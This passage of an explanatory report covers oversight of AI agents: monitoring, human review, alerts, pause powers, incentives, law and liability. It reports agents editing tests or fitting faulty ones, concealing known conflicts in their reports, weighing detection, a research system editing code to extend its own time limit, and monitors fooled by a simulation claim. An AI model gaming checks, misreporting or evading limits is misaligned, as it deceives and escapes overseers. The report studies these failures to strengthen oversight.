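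Sampling works for heavy traffic but can easily miss rare acts. If the firm logged one in a thousand of its agent's actions at random, it would have about a 4% chance of recording at least one of the forty approaches to other projects (1 − 0.999⁴⁰). At one in ten, the chance would be about 99%. Since there are so few approaches, the firm can log all of them and sample only the routine work.

The claim that monitoring at scale doesn't exist needs qualification because it rests on examples, not a survey, and because a month later Anthropic made a classifier the default reviewer of actions in Claude Code. But that classifier covers only one company's product. Scattered records are a problem for the code host, as they are for the bank. A shared format for agents' records, which the paper also recommends, would help if the companies agreed to exchange those records.

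One argument for monitoring agents even when their actions are strictly limited is that limits work only against failures that somebody predicted. The engineer's delegation token has this weakness.

### Why a person in the loop is not enough

Many companies and policymakers rely on a "human in the loop", a person who supervises the agent and can step in. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, examines what this person would need to succeed. It draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists gave ordinary research tasks to coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and judged whether the agents' methods were scientifically acceptable.

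The study describes three ways of overseeing an agent, the first of which is auditing its work afterwards. One agent was asked to compare how fruit flies moved with a light on and off by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Instead, it used only one fly. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted range, and the team found the mistake only by reviewing the agent's steps. Such reviews take time. In another research group's test, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

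The second is live monitoring, in which the overseer has to understand the work as it happens. A researcher identified as Ryo demonstrated a quick check for one task, a graph of the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. In a walking fly the two lines should alternate, and if they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Ryo could learn more from a glance at the graph than from a scrolling log. But the graph could still look plausible if the agent had attached every label to the wrong video frame, which can happen when data pass between two programming languages that start counting at different numbers.

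The third, steering, means setting limits and giving guidance before the agent starts. The laboratory team debated how much guidance to give, since the agent needs enough that it doesn't have to guess at the method, but not so much that the scientist has already done most of the thinking.

Passi and Singh call reliance on a human in the loop a fallacy because it assumes that placing a person in the process is enough to provide oversight. To intervene in time, that person must know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, and have real control over it. In the products they observed, builders put more effort into ways of intervening, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, than into helping users understand what the agent had done. Users who can stop an agent but don't understand its actions can easily be blamed for its failures, like the operators in Elish's moral crumple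 zones.

The fieldwork shows how oversight can fail, but not how often. The evidence on live monitoring is the thinnest, because the team mostly examined runs after they had finished. The team also divides responsibility only between builders and deployers, since nobody outside the laboratory had a stake in its flies. Ryo's graph still suggests a useful check for the firm. Each day, the engineer could look at how many of other people's projects her agent has contacted, which should nearly always be zero.

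### Telling agents that an auditor is watching

An engineer who can't review everything her agent does might hope that it will behave better if it is told she could check any of its work. Two experiments from late 2026 tested whether a notice about a human auditor has this effect.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave agents 20 small programming tasks. Each came with five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. An agent could pass all five only by editing the tests or writing code to fit the faulty one, and the researchers counted either as cheating. Five models did every task under three levels of pressure, with and without a notice that a human auditor would review every file change, for 600 runs in total.

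The notice reduced the odds of cheating by 40%, but the result was not statistically significant after a planned correction for testing several hypotheses (adjusted p = 0.093). Results also varied greatly between models. The last two models in the table were added after the planned experiment.

| Model | Cheated without the notice | Cheated with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
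| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

The drop in Kimi K3's cheating looks like deterrence, though Lemieux and Abouzeid found nothing similar in the real incidents. DeepSeek and Qwen cheated about as much with the notice as without it, but in the runs where they cheated, their reasoning mentioned possible detection much more often (53% against 18% for DeepSeek, and 62% against 17% for Qwen). A deployer would have to test the notice on its own model and retest it whenever it changed models.

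It worked far better to tell the models that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. With this instruction and no auditor, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. Ozer and Nti added this comparison after the main experiment, and the instruction settles only a conflict that its writer already knew about. For a deployer who knows of such a conflict, stating the rule is more useful than announcing an auditor.

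In the second experiment, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, formed 420 teams, each with three agents running on the same model and a fourth member that the researchers controlled. The 1,260 agents had contradictory tasks of the same kind, a shared chat, and an instruction not to discuss their tasks. The researchers told half of the teams that a human auditor reviewed the chat.

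The share of agents in those teams that posted about their tasks doubled, from 3.2% to 6.3%, when it should have fallen if the auditor had deterred them. But only 60 agents posted anything, and about 43 of them ran on DeepSeek, whose agents posted nearly as often without the notice. For the other six models combined, the published percentages imply that about 16 agents posted with the notice and one without it.

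Most of the posts pointed out the faulty test, and 12 addressed "the team lead". Ozer and colleagues suggest that the agents treated the auditor as someone to report to. The notice did not reliably make them report a teammate that admitted cheating. In their final reports, 31% did so with the notice and 29% without it.

For a firm that monitors its agents' messages, an announcement can therefore produce both more rule-breaking on the channel and better information. Judged only by the number of forbidden posts, the monitoring would seem to have failed. A firm that wants its agents to report problems should tell them so and give them an address for reports, which the OpenAI agents of July did not have. How well that would work is unknown. Nearly 94% of the agents with the notice posted nothing, but their instructions had also told them to keep quiet about their work.

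Both experiments used small tasks in sealed environments, where no outsiders could be harmed. Neither gives a reason to treat a notice about monitoring as a substitute for actual monitoring. It may still be right for the firm to tell people that it will read their messages.

### What automated monitors add

Wikipedia relied on automated monitors long before AI agents arrived. *ORES* (2019), which describes a machine-learning service for rating edits, estimates that people checking ten edits a minute would need 483 hours of work a day to review the 290,000 daily edits across all languages. A reasonably good model can cut the number of edits to review by 90%, to about 48 hours of work a day, and still flag nearly all the most blatant vandalism for review. A small wiki may then need only one or two part-time volunteers to do the reviewing.

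Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, examined what happens when such a monitor stops working. ClueBot NG, a program that detects and undoes vandalism on the English Wikipedia, broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time, which created natural experiments. While the bot was down, bad edits stayed up almost twice as long overall before being reverted. Wikipedia reverted a smaller share of these edits during the outages, but it did eventually revert them.

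The Signpost's *Recent research* (2013), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, adds that bots made the vast majority of their reverts within a minute of the edit. When ClueBot NG was down, no other tool took over these fast reverts. The bot therefore mainly saved time, while people and other tools provided the backup. The outages were not randomly timed, so something else may have differed in those weeks, but four separate outages with the same result make a coincidence less likely.

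Delays matter more when the harm can't be undone. A revert restores a vandalised article, though some readers will already have been misled. Removing the malicious package from PyPI after an hour did not help the systems that had already run it. When harm is irreversible, people who catch up eventually are a poor substitute for a monitor that works in seconds. Wikipedia also had thousands of volunteers to take over, while the teacher with the chemistry wiki has none.

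A monitor should be set differently depending on whether it acts alone or calls a person. *Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata* (2017) distinguishes bots that undo edits themselves from tools that pick out edits for people to review. A tool for reviewers should miss as little as possible, even if it raises some false alarms. A bot that acts alone has to be much surer. Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG* page says the bot catches about 40% of vandalism if it is allowed to wrongly flag 0.1% of good edits, and 55% if it is allowed to flag 0.25%.

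How sensitive a monitor should be also depends on how severe its automatic response is. If it only holds the agent's messages to other projects until the engineer looks, a false alarm causes a short delay, so the firm can use a sensitive setting. A code host that automatically suspends whole accounts needs to require stronger evidence before acting.

### Monitors with the same blind spots

A second monitor helps only if it catches what the first one misses. But automated monitors often share weaknesses with one another and with the agents they watch. At Anthropic, for example, monitors accepted an agent's claim that it was in a simulation.

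In the contradictory programming tasks, a monitor that checked only whether the tests passed would have approved most of the cheating, because it would have relied on the same faulty test. Reading the agents' final reports would have been little better. In 97% of 467 cheating runs, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning, but it explained the conflict clearly in its report in only 30%. Ozer and Nti had planned to find the honest reports with a keyword search. The search found 95, whereas two AI models found 259 that disclosed the conflict at least partly, many in vague technical phrases.

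AI models that judge text have weaknesses, including a tendency to favour text written by the same model. To reduce this, Ozer and colleagues used judges from two different companies, hid which model had written each text, and had a person settle disagreements. The judges agreed 93% of the time on whether a cheating agent had called cheating normal. But such statements were rare, so two judges who nearly always answered no would also have agreed nearly always. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect), was only 0.52. A company told that its two monitors agree 99% of the time should ask for a figure corrected for chance.

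A monitor may also fail to process the material it is meant to examine. Ozer and Nti had to replace one judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, because its service blocked most of the prompts containing other models' reasoning. Hugging Face had the same problem with commercial models during its investigation. Operators should test for this before an emergency.

Monitors that use different evidence are less likely to fail together. The firm could combine a check on permissions, a count of projects contacted, and complaints from maintainers. The complaints are the most independent, since they don't depend on the firm's software or any model it uses.

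### Who receives an alert

Wikipedia connects a monitoring bot to people with the power to act. After undoing serious vandalism, ClueBot NG adds the account responsible to a page where administrators consider whether to intervene. Once an administrator has decided, another bot removes the entry. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018) counted 54,946 cases on this page of one bot undoing another's edit. The bots were maintaining a shared list, although their edits looked like conflict.

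In the running example, alerts should go to the engineer, or to a named colleague during the engineer's nights off, weekends and holidays. Passi and Singh recommend that deployers treat such duties as part of the job and provide time and training for them. A useful alert would show what the agent is trying to do, in whose project, and how many other projects it has approached that day. It would also have a button that pauses the agent.

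She also needs a deadline, like the 30 minutes that OpenAI now allows its staff, because people usually put off alerts that can wait. Suppose the firm's agent approaches forty projects in a four-hour afternoon, or one every six minutes. With a 30-minute limit, it would reach about five before the pause. If an alert sent on Friday went unanswered until Monday, the agent would reach all forty.

Five people can't always answer within 30 minutes, so the firm should have the monitor hold the agent's messages and proposals to outsiders as soon as it raises an alert. They stay on hold until someone releases them, just as a code change waits for its maintainer. Meanwhile, the agent can continue to answer bug reports in the firm's own project.

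### How an outsider reports an agent

The monitor will miss some problems, and the maintainer may be the first to notice them. Reporting the agent needs to take her only seconds, because closing the proposal is that quick and already solves her own problem. A button on the proposal's page could send a report to both the firm and the code host, with the proposal and the agent's identifier attached. She shouldn't have to prove that the account is an agent. If the account has no identifier, the report goes only to the host.

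The maintainer should get a receipt for her report and later learn its outcome, since people who hear nothing may not report again. The page could show that somebody has reported the proposal, and the host could keep her name from the firm. On a project with one maintainer, the firm would probably guess who reported it, so withholding her name offers limited protection against the kind of public attack the matplotlib volunteer suffered.

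A report button that is easy to use also makes it easy for a competitor, or someone who dislikes all agents, to file false reports. The host should check each report against its own record of what the account did before taking any lasting action.

Agents should be able to use the same reporting channel. A maintainer's review agent that recognises an unwanted change could then report it to a person instead of posting an objection that nobody reads. The agent would need instructions to do so.

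### Who may stop the agent

Anyone at the firm should be able to pause its agent without asking permission. Only the engineer or her named colleague should be able to restart it, and they should have to give a written reason. Restarting needs more care because a mistaken restart wastes other people's work, while a mistaken pause only loses the firm a few hours of the agent's work.

The pause has to work without the agent's cooperation. Passi and Singh recall a 2024 test in which an automated research system from the company Sakana AI hit a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend it. The firm should therefore pause its agent by withdrawing its access at the code host, where the agent can't restore it.

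Outsiders should have narrower powers. The maintainer can bar the agent from her own project, but if any account holder could stop any agent everywhere, a single false report could shut down a useful service. Only administrators can use ClueBot NG's emergency shutoff button, and everyone else reports malfunctions on a noticeboard.

The code host is the fallback if the firm doesn't respond. It could limit an account to its owner's projects after reports from three unrelated projects, and suspend the account if the firm hasn't replied within a day. If each maintainer has about a 14% chance of recognising the agent's change as harmful and reporting it, as in the earlier example with an identifier, the third report would arrive after the agent had approached about 22 projects on average. If everyone who recognised the problem reported it, the chance would be 22.5%, and the third report would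 still take about 13 projects. The host can act sooner by looking for accounts that approach many projects in a short time, which requires no reports. If the agent runs on a hosted model, the model's developer can cut it off if it moves to another site.

The table matches each part of this arrangement with a reason people fail to act and a sign that the part isn't working.

| Part | Reason for inaction it addresses | Sign of failure |
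|---|---|---|
| Named recipient with cover | Everyone assumes that someone else will act | Nobody opens weekend alerts until Monday |
| Time limit, with messages on hold | Unsure staff let the agent continue | Staff release messages in bulk, without reading them |
| Authority to pause | The person who notices lacks the access keys or fears a quarrel | Colleagues ask the engineer first, or she reverses their pauses without giving a reason |
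| Fallback at the code host | The deployer is absent, anonymous or unwilling | Reports pass the deadline and the account stays active |
| One-click report with a receipt | Reporting is tedious, risky or apparently pointless | Maintainers close many of the agent's proposals but report none |

If a channel receives no reports, the agent may be behaving well or the button may be broken. The firm can check by staging a false emergency, such as an unapproved message to a test project of its own, and timing how long the pause takes. It should also do this at weekends, without warning whoever is on duty. One successful drill is weak evidence that the arrangement works. Even if the firm ran a drill every month and passed all twelve in a year, the arrangement could still be failing as often as 22% of the time (at 95% confidence, since 0.78¹² is about 0.05).

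## Holding each party to its duty

After passing its drills for a year, a five-person firm will be tempted to drop its weekend cover. As far as it knows, its agent has done nothing wrong, and a failure would mostly harm strangers. The other parties will be similarly tempted, because each has a duty that takes time or money every week and mainly protects other people. Somebody has to give all of them reasons to keep doing their duties.

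### Why watchers need a reason to act

The idea of a super controller, someone who gives watchers reasons to prevent crime, began with the crime consultant Rana Sampson. She had noticed that the best police work often consisted of finding ways to reward other people for preventing crime or penalize them for failing to. *Super Controllers and Crime Prevention* (Sampson, Eck and Dunham, 2010) developed this idea into an extension of routine activity theory. It uses the incentives that handlers, guardians and place managers face to explain why they are absent or ineffective.

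A watcher will tend to do nothing if acting costs more than doing nothing. Suppose a code host spends $20 in staff time to suspend a harmful agent and has a 5% chance of losing a customer worth $1,000. Acting then costs $70 on average. If ignoring the report costs the host only $10, because some maintainers eventually leave, it has a financial reason to ignore the report. A $500 penalty for ignored reports would change this only if the host expected to pay it more than 12% of the time ((70 − 10) ÷ 500). A review tool that reduced staff time would also help, as would a rule protecting the host from complaints about honest mistakes.

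*Super Controllers*, an earlier talk by Sampson and Eck (2008), lists ten kinds of super controller, including insurers, courts, regulators, the media and business partners. In one of its cases, a nightclub's owner and manager ignored repeated police requests to reduce assaults. The police then took their evidence to the owner of the shopping centre that housed the club, who ended the club's lease.

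A super controller, by their definition, influences only watchers, never the offender, target or place directly. A code host that suspends the firm's agent is therefore acting as a place manager. If the host instead threatens to close the firm's account unless somebody reviews the agent's proposals, it is acting as a super controller. The model's supplier can do the same by threatening to cut off the firm's access to the model.

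| Party | Why it might not act | Who could change that | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Stopping a test delays a valuable model | Regulators, courts, large customers | Penalties for unreported incidents, or contracts that require monitoring |
| Deployer | The harm falls on strangers, and nobody sees an unread log | The code host, an insurer, the model's supplier | Make access or the premium depend on a working pause |
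| Platform | Suspending a customer loses fees and invites complaints | Courts, the press, maintainers who could leave | Publish how long reports wait for an answer |
| User | Reading prompts takes time that nobody pays for | Her employer, or the company behind the product | Count supervision as work and ask fewer, clearer questions |

Watchers also have excuses. In Sampson and Eck's examples, a landlord insists she has done all she can about drug dealing, and a motel manager explains that head office won't let him ask guests for identification. A deployer's natural excuse is that the agent acted on its own.

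The evidence for the theory consists mostly of success stories from police officers, and Sampson and Eck acknowledge that they have no data on how often super controllers work. Super controllers also need incentives. A state alcohol authority with a small staff was slow to act against a violent nightclub, but acted decisively once police showed that the licensed owner was a front for a convicted criminal, because it treated hidden ownership as a priority. An AI regulator with few staff may behave similarly, and forty unwanted code proposals are unlikely to be a priority. Pressure on the five-person firm is more likely to come from the code host.

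### What the law requires in December 2026

The main rules differ in whom they bind, and several do not yet apply.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Human oversight, logs, monitoring and incident reports | Main duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Their developers | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | Applies |
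| EU AI Act, transparency | Providers of systems that deal directly with people | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | Applies |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Report critical safety incidents | Applies |
| California's AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Not to argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously | Applies |
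| UK regulators' joint paper | Organisations already under existing law | Meet existing duties whether or not an agent does the work | A statement of early views, not a new law |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Organisations that deploy agents | Limit agents and make named people accountable | Voluntary |

The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes systems used for hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. The provider of such a system, the company that develops it or puts it on the market under its own name, must build it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. An employer that forced its engineer to approve 200 actions a day, without the means to judge them, would have trouble meeting that standard.

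These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July delayed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the new dates apply to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. The duties to monitor a high-risk system after its release and to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, are in a different chapter. But the rules for which systems count as high-risk are in the delayed sections, so the reporting duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

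Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, already have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the amendments also expanded the office's enforcement role.

Almost none of these rules would apply to the firm in the running example, because fixing bugs in accounting software is not on the high-risk list. The transparency rule might apply, if the firm or its supplier counts as the provider of an agent meant to write to people. The provider would then have to make sure that a maintainer in the EU doesn't mistake the agent for a human contributor.

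California's SB 53 applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, a total that only very large training runs reach. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a public authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also requires a channel for the public to report such incidents, so outsiders do not have to rely on the developer to do so.

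AB 316, another California law, bars a deployer facing a lawsuit from arguing that nobody is liable because the agent acted autonomously. The deployer can still argue that it was careful or that something else caused the harm.

UK regulators reached a similar position without a new law. The DRCF, a forum of the four regulators responsible for competition, financial services, data protection and communications, published *The Future of Agentic AI* in March 2026. A&O Shearman's *DRCF paper on the future of agentic AI* summarises their view that an organisation's responsibility for obeying the law stays the same however autonomous its agent is. According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, the competition regulator also expects traders to adjust an agent's workflows promptly if its results break consumer law. It considers speed especially important when an agent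 deals with many people, as the firm's agent did across forty projects in one afternoon.

This principle can be hard to put into practice. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) quotes a review for the UK's financial regulator that warns of a potential gap between an AI system's decisions and the regulator's ability to find a responsible party. A firm can be fully responsible in law even if nobody inside it had real control over what its agent did.

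Singapore's framework, published in January 2026, comes closest to a practical guide for deployers. It advises them to limit an agent's access and autonomy before use, decide which actions need human approval, monitor the agent afterwards, and tell users what they remain responsible for. Because the framework is voluntary, it needs a super controller, such as a large customer that makes compliance a condition of its contract.

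### Whether a platform may exclude a user's agent

A platform with a duty to suspend harmful agents also needs the right to exclude them. Amazon and the AI search company Perplexity have been fighting over that right since November 2025.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of what the user sees, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click, but the user's own browser contacts Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Amazon told Perplexity in advance that such products were not welcome. Perplexity declined to send the line of text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stay out while the case continued.

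On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted that order. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court held that the assistant is a tool, not a person, and that on these facts the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that this turned a familiar dispute about whether access was authorised into one about who had accessed the site. The court also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals for using an AI browser. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the latest ruling, on 10 September, left the August decision in place.

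The decision does not give agents a right to enter. The court ruled only on a temporary order, based on the facts then before it, under the federal hacking law and its California equivalent. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as saying that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

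Contracts can be effective. The data company hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles and won an earlier appeal under the same hacking law. LinkedIn then won on its user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages against hiQ and a permanent ban on the copying.

Amazon has now turned to contract law as well. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a notice that unauthorised agents break the terms its customers have accepted. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, whereas Meta says the agent can't see passwords. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. That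 objection is commercial, and a platform can use its power to exclude agents to protect its sales as easily as to protect its users.

A code host can therefore write rules for agents into its terms and block accounts that break them, though it can't count on the hacking law to help. The firm in the running example has less protection than Perplexity had. Its agent runs on the firm's own account without a separate user at a browser, so a court couldn't easily attribute the access to anyone else.

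Under the ruling, a developer that sells agents to the public may reduce its own legal risk and increase the user's by routing every action through the user's device. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users instead. If so, users could become another moral crumple zone, liable for an agent whose design they did not choose.

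### What the rules leave out

Nobody knows how far a model's developer is liable when someone else's agent causes harm. The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant in other kinds of lawsuit, even though Perplexity had built the whole product, not just a model. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) still found essential gaps in liability as of 2 December, especially for model developers.

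Reed and colleagues explain why holding only the firm that uses an agent responsible is not enough. The developer may know of a weakness and keep it confidential, or may not know of it. A weakness may also arise only when one company's model interacts with another company's software. Reed and colleagues would keep the firm as the main responsible party but also regulate developers and integrators, in proportion to what each knew and could have prevented. Microsoft, which both develops and deploys AI, funded the research.

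The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. But only individuals can claim, and only for losses such as injury or damage to private property and data. If an agent's code change corrupted a company's business records, the company could not claim under the directive, and a maintainer could not claim for an hour of lost time.

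Platforms where other people's agents act have few duties specific to agents. The EU's AI Act places duties mainly on those who supply or use AI systems, and a platform does neither merely by owning a site that an agent visits. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a code host to let people report illegal content, and to give reasons when it removes such content or suspends an account. But a polite, unwanted code proposal is usually legal, so the host's duty to back up the deployer comes mostly from its own terms and any pressure its customers can apply.

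Rules for deployers can't be enforced against a deployer nobody can identify. Cities have the same problem with absent landlords. Sampson and Eck describe how Tacoma, Washington, requires owners of rental property to register contact details for themselves and their managers, and to update them every year. When an agent runs on a hosted model, the model's developer usually has the customer's billing details and could play a similar role to the city's register. When a deployer runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there may be no equivalent.

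Many incidents also fall outside the legal definitions. SB 53's critical safety incidents include the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so it would probably have to fit this last description, and lawyers could dispute whether it did. The blog post attacking the matplotlib maintainer plainly doesn't qualify.

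The AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly. Its definition includes serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but wasting fifteen minutes forty times would not qualify either.

Under both laws, the reporting period starts when the company discovers the incident or becomes aware of it. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so a 15-day period would start in August and the seven months before would not count as delay. These deadlines encourage quick reporting but give a company no reason to look for incidents sooner.

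### Strict liability, negligence and insurance

Liability can fill some of these gaps because it doesn't depend on a list of reportable events. A firm pays for harm under negligence only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm its agent causes, however careful it was.

American courts sometimes judge reasonable care by Judge Learned Hand's formula, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose the firm can check its agent's messages to outsiders weekly, daily or not at all. With the invented annual figures below, a court applying this formula would treat weekly checks as reasonable care.

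| Checks | Cost of checks | Expected harm to outsiders | Firm's cost, strict liability | Firm's cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Weekly | $600 | $500 | $1,100 | $600 |
| Daily | $2,400 | $200 | $2,600 | $2,400 |

Without liability, the firm pays least by running no checks. Under either kind of liability, it pays least by running weekly checks, which also minimise the total cost to everybody. Under negligence, though, the maintainers bear the remaining $500 of harm.

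That $500 affects whether the firm should run the agent at all, as the economist Steven Shavell showed for accidents in general. If the agent saves the firm $900 a year, the firm will keep it under negligence, because it pays only $600. But the total cost to the firm and everyone else is $1,100. Under strict liability, the firm would pay the full amount, so it would stop using the agent.

Under strict liability, the victim also doesn't have to prove carelessness. A maintainer can't see the firm's logs, so under a negligence rule, a firm that keeps no logs might be harder to sue than one that keeps good ones.

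Strict liability can also lead a firm to shut down an agent that is worth running. If the agent's bug fixes were worth another $400 a year to people who use the software for free, its total benefit would be $1,300, more than its total cost. The firm would receive only $900 of that and would still shut the agent down. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) lists benefits to others, complexity and opacity as the few features that distinguish AI from ordinary products.

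He argues that existing law can still work despite AI's unpredictability. Courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure whether a patient would have recovered with better treatment. He also suggests classifying inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect instead of a design defect. American law generally imposes strict liability for manufacturing defects, while the victim of a design defect often has to show that a better design was available. This classification would put more of the cost on developers, but a maintainer would still have to trace a bad code change back to the data that caused it.

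Strict liability for harm to outsiders makes more sense for deployers than for developers. A deployer chooses how much its agent does and in whose space, while outsiders have no say. A developer can't see most of those choices, so under strict liability it would have to charge careful customers for the harm done by careless ones. Developers that publish open weights may have no customers to charge. Holding developers liable for defects they could have found or fixed is easier to defend.

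Neither strict liability nor negligence works if nobody can find the firm, so a liability law would do little on a code host full of anonymous accounts. In the example, weekly checks cost $600 and reduce the harm by $1,500. Under strict liability, they save the firm money only if victims identify it and recover their losses more than 40% of the time (600 ÷ 1,500). Under negligence, the threshold is 30% (600 ÷ 2,000), because a careless firm pays for all the harm traced to it.

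The firm may also be too poor to pay for the damage. Suppose its agent has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $5 million in damage. The expected harm is $5,000 a year, but a firm with $50,000 in assets can lose at most $50 a year on average, so it has little financial reason to prevent the disaster. Compulsory insurance would help compensate victims and make the firm pay for the risk through its premium. The insurer would also have reason to ask whether anybody reads the alerts, much as the insurer Sampson and Eck describe threatens to charge a landlord more because of drug dealing on the property.

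An insured firm may also become less careful, which is why insurers usually make customers pay part of each loss. Premiums are hard to set because the public record of agent incidents is small and comes mostly from tests, so it is of little use in estimating the risk from a bug-fixing agent. Many firms may also have losses at the same time. An insurer of 1,000 unrelated firms, each with a 1% chance of a claim each year, can expect about ten claims in most years. If all the firms' agents run on one model with the same flaw, the insurer could receive no claims for decades and then 1,000 in a week. Requiring insurance for every small agent would be premature, but requiring it makes more sense for agents that can move money or change widely used software.

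### Checking that a duty is being performed

An insurer or code host that rewards good oversight needs to distinguish it from a well-written policy. Five measures would help. The scorecard shows invented results for the firm over three months and the easiest ways to misread them.

| Measure | Result | Target | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged incidents caught | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | The cases are easy, or the engineer knows when to expect them |
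| Share of actions monitored | 99.4% of all actions; 70% of those that reach outsiders | 100% of those that reach outsiders | Routine work hides the gap, and the monitor's alerts may go unread |
| Time to notice, from the start of the conduct | Median 50 minutes; longest 9 days | Under 1 hour | Leaves out problems that nobody noticed |
| Time to act, from the alert until the agent stops | Median 12 minutes; longest 3 hours | Under 30 minutes | Staff pause the agent at every alert and restart it without looking |
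| Problems first found by outsiders | 6 of 16 | Under 2 in 10 | Falls if outsiders give up on reporting |

Somebody other than the engineer should choose the staged incidents, and some should look as harmless as the real ones do. Catching eight out of ten doesn't show whether the firm has missed its target, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94% (at 95% confidence). With 48 catches out of 60, the range would narrow to about 68% to 88%. A small firm could pool results with others that use the same agent software, although this would test the software better than it would test the firm's own staff.

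The share of actions monitored can be high even when the dangerous actions go unmonitored. The firm's agent took 5,000 actions, of which 100 reached outsiders. The monitor covered all 4,900 internal actions but only 70 of the 100 that reached outsiders, or 99.4% of all actions. For a developer, the equivalent measure is the share of its training and testing that it monitors live.

The last measure can help estimate how many problems everyone missed. Suppose the firm found 12 problems, outsiders found 8, and 4 of these were the same, for a total of 16 different problems. The firm found half of the outsiders' eight. If it finds half of all problems, its own 12 suggest that there were 24, so about eight remain undiscovered:

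estimated total = (found by the firm × found by outsiders) ÷ found by both = (12 × 8) ÷ 4 = 24

Biologists use the same method to count fish. They mark some and see how many of those turn up in a second catch. The method assumes the two searches are independent. If the firm and the outsiders both find mainly the obvious problems, the true number is higher than 24. The estimate is also rough because only four problems turned up in both searches.

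The missing eight problems also affect the median time to notice. If the firm or an outsider noticed nine of the 16 known problems within an hour, the median is under an hour and the firm meets its target. Counting the other eight as still unnoticed would raise the median above an hour. The firm should therefore recalculate old results whenever it discovers an old problem, even though this will make its past record look worse.

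Attaching penalties to these measures can make them less reliable. If an insurer raises the premium for every problem the firm reports, the firm will look less carefully for problems. It would be better to charge much less for problems the firm reports before anyone else does. If the insurer charges $100 for a reported problem and $1,000 for a concealed one it discovers, reporting is cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery is above 10%. The insurer would still need an independent source, such as the code host's record of complaints, to learn about concealed problems.

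The host's performance needs measuring too. A maintainers' association could file test reports about a harmless account set up for the test and time the replies, if the host's managers agreed and its abuse team didn't know which reports were tests. The host could tie the agent's permissions to the firm's drill results. After a failed drill, the agent could keep fixing bugs in the firm's own project, but its proposals to other people's projects would wait for the engineer until the firm passed the next drill.
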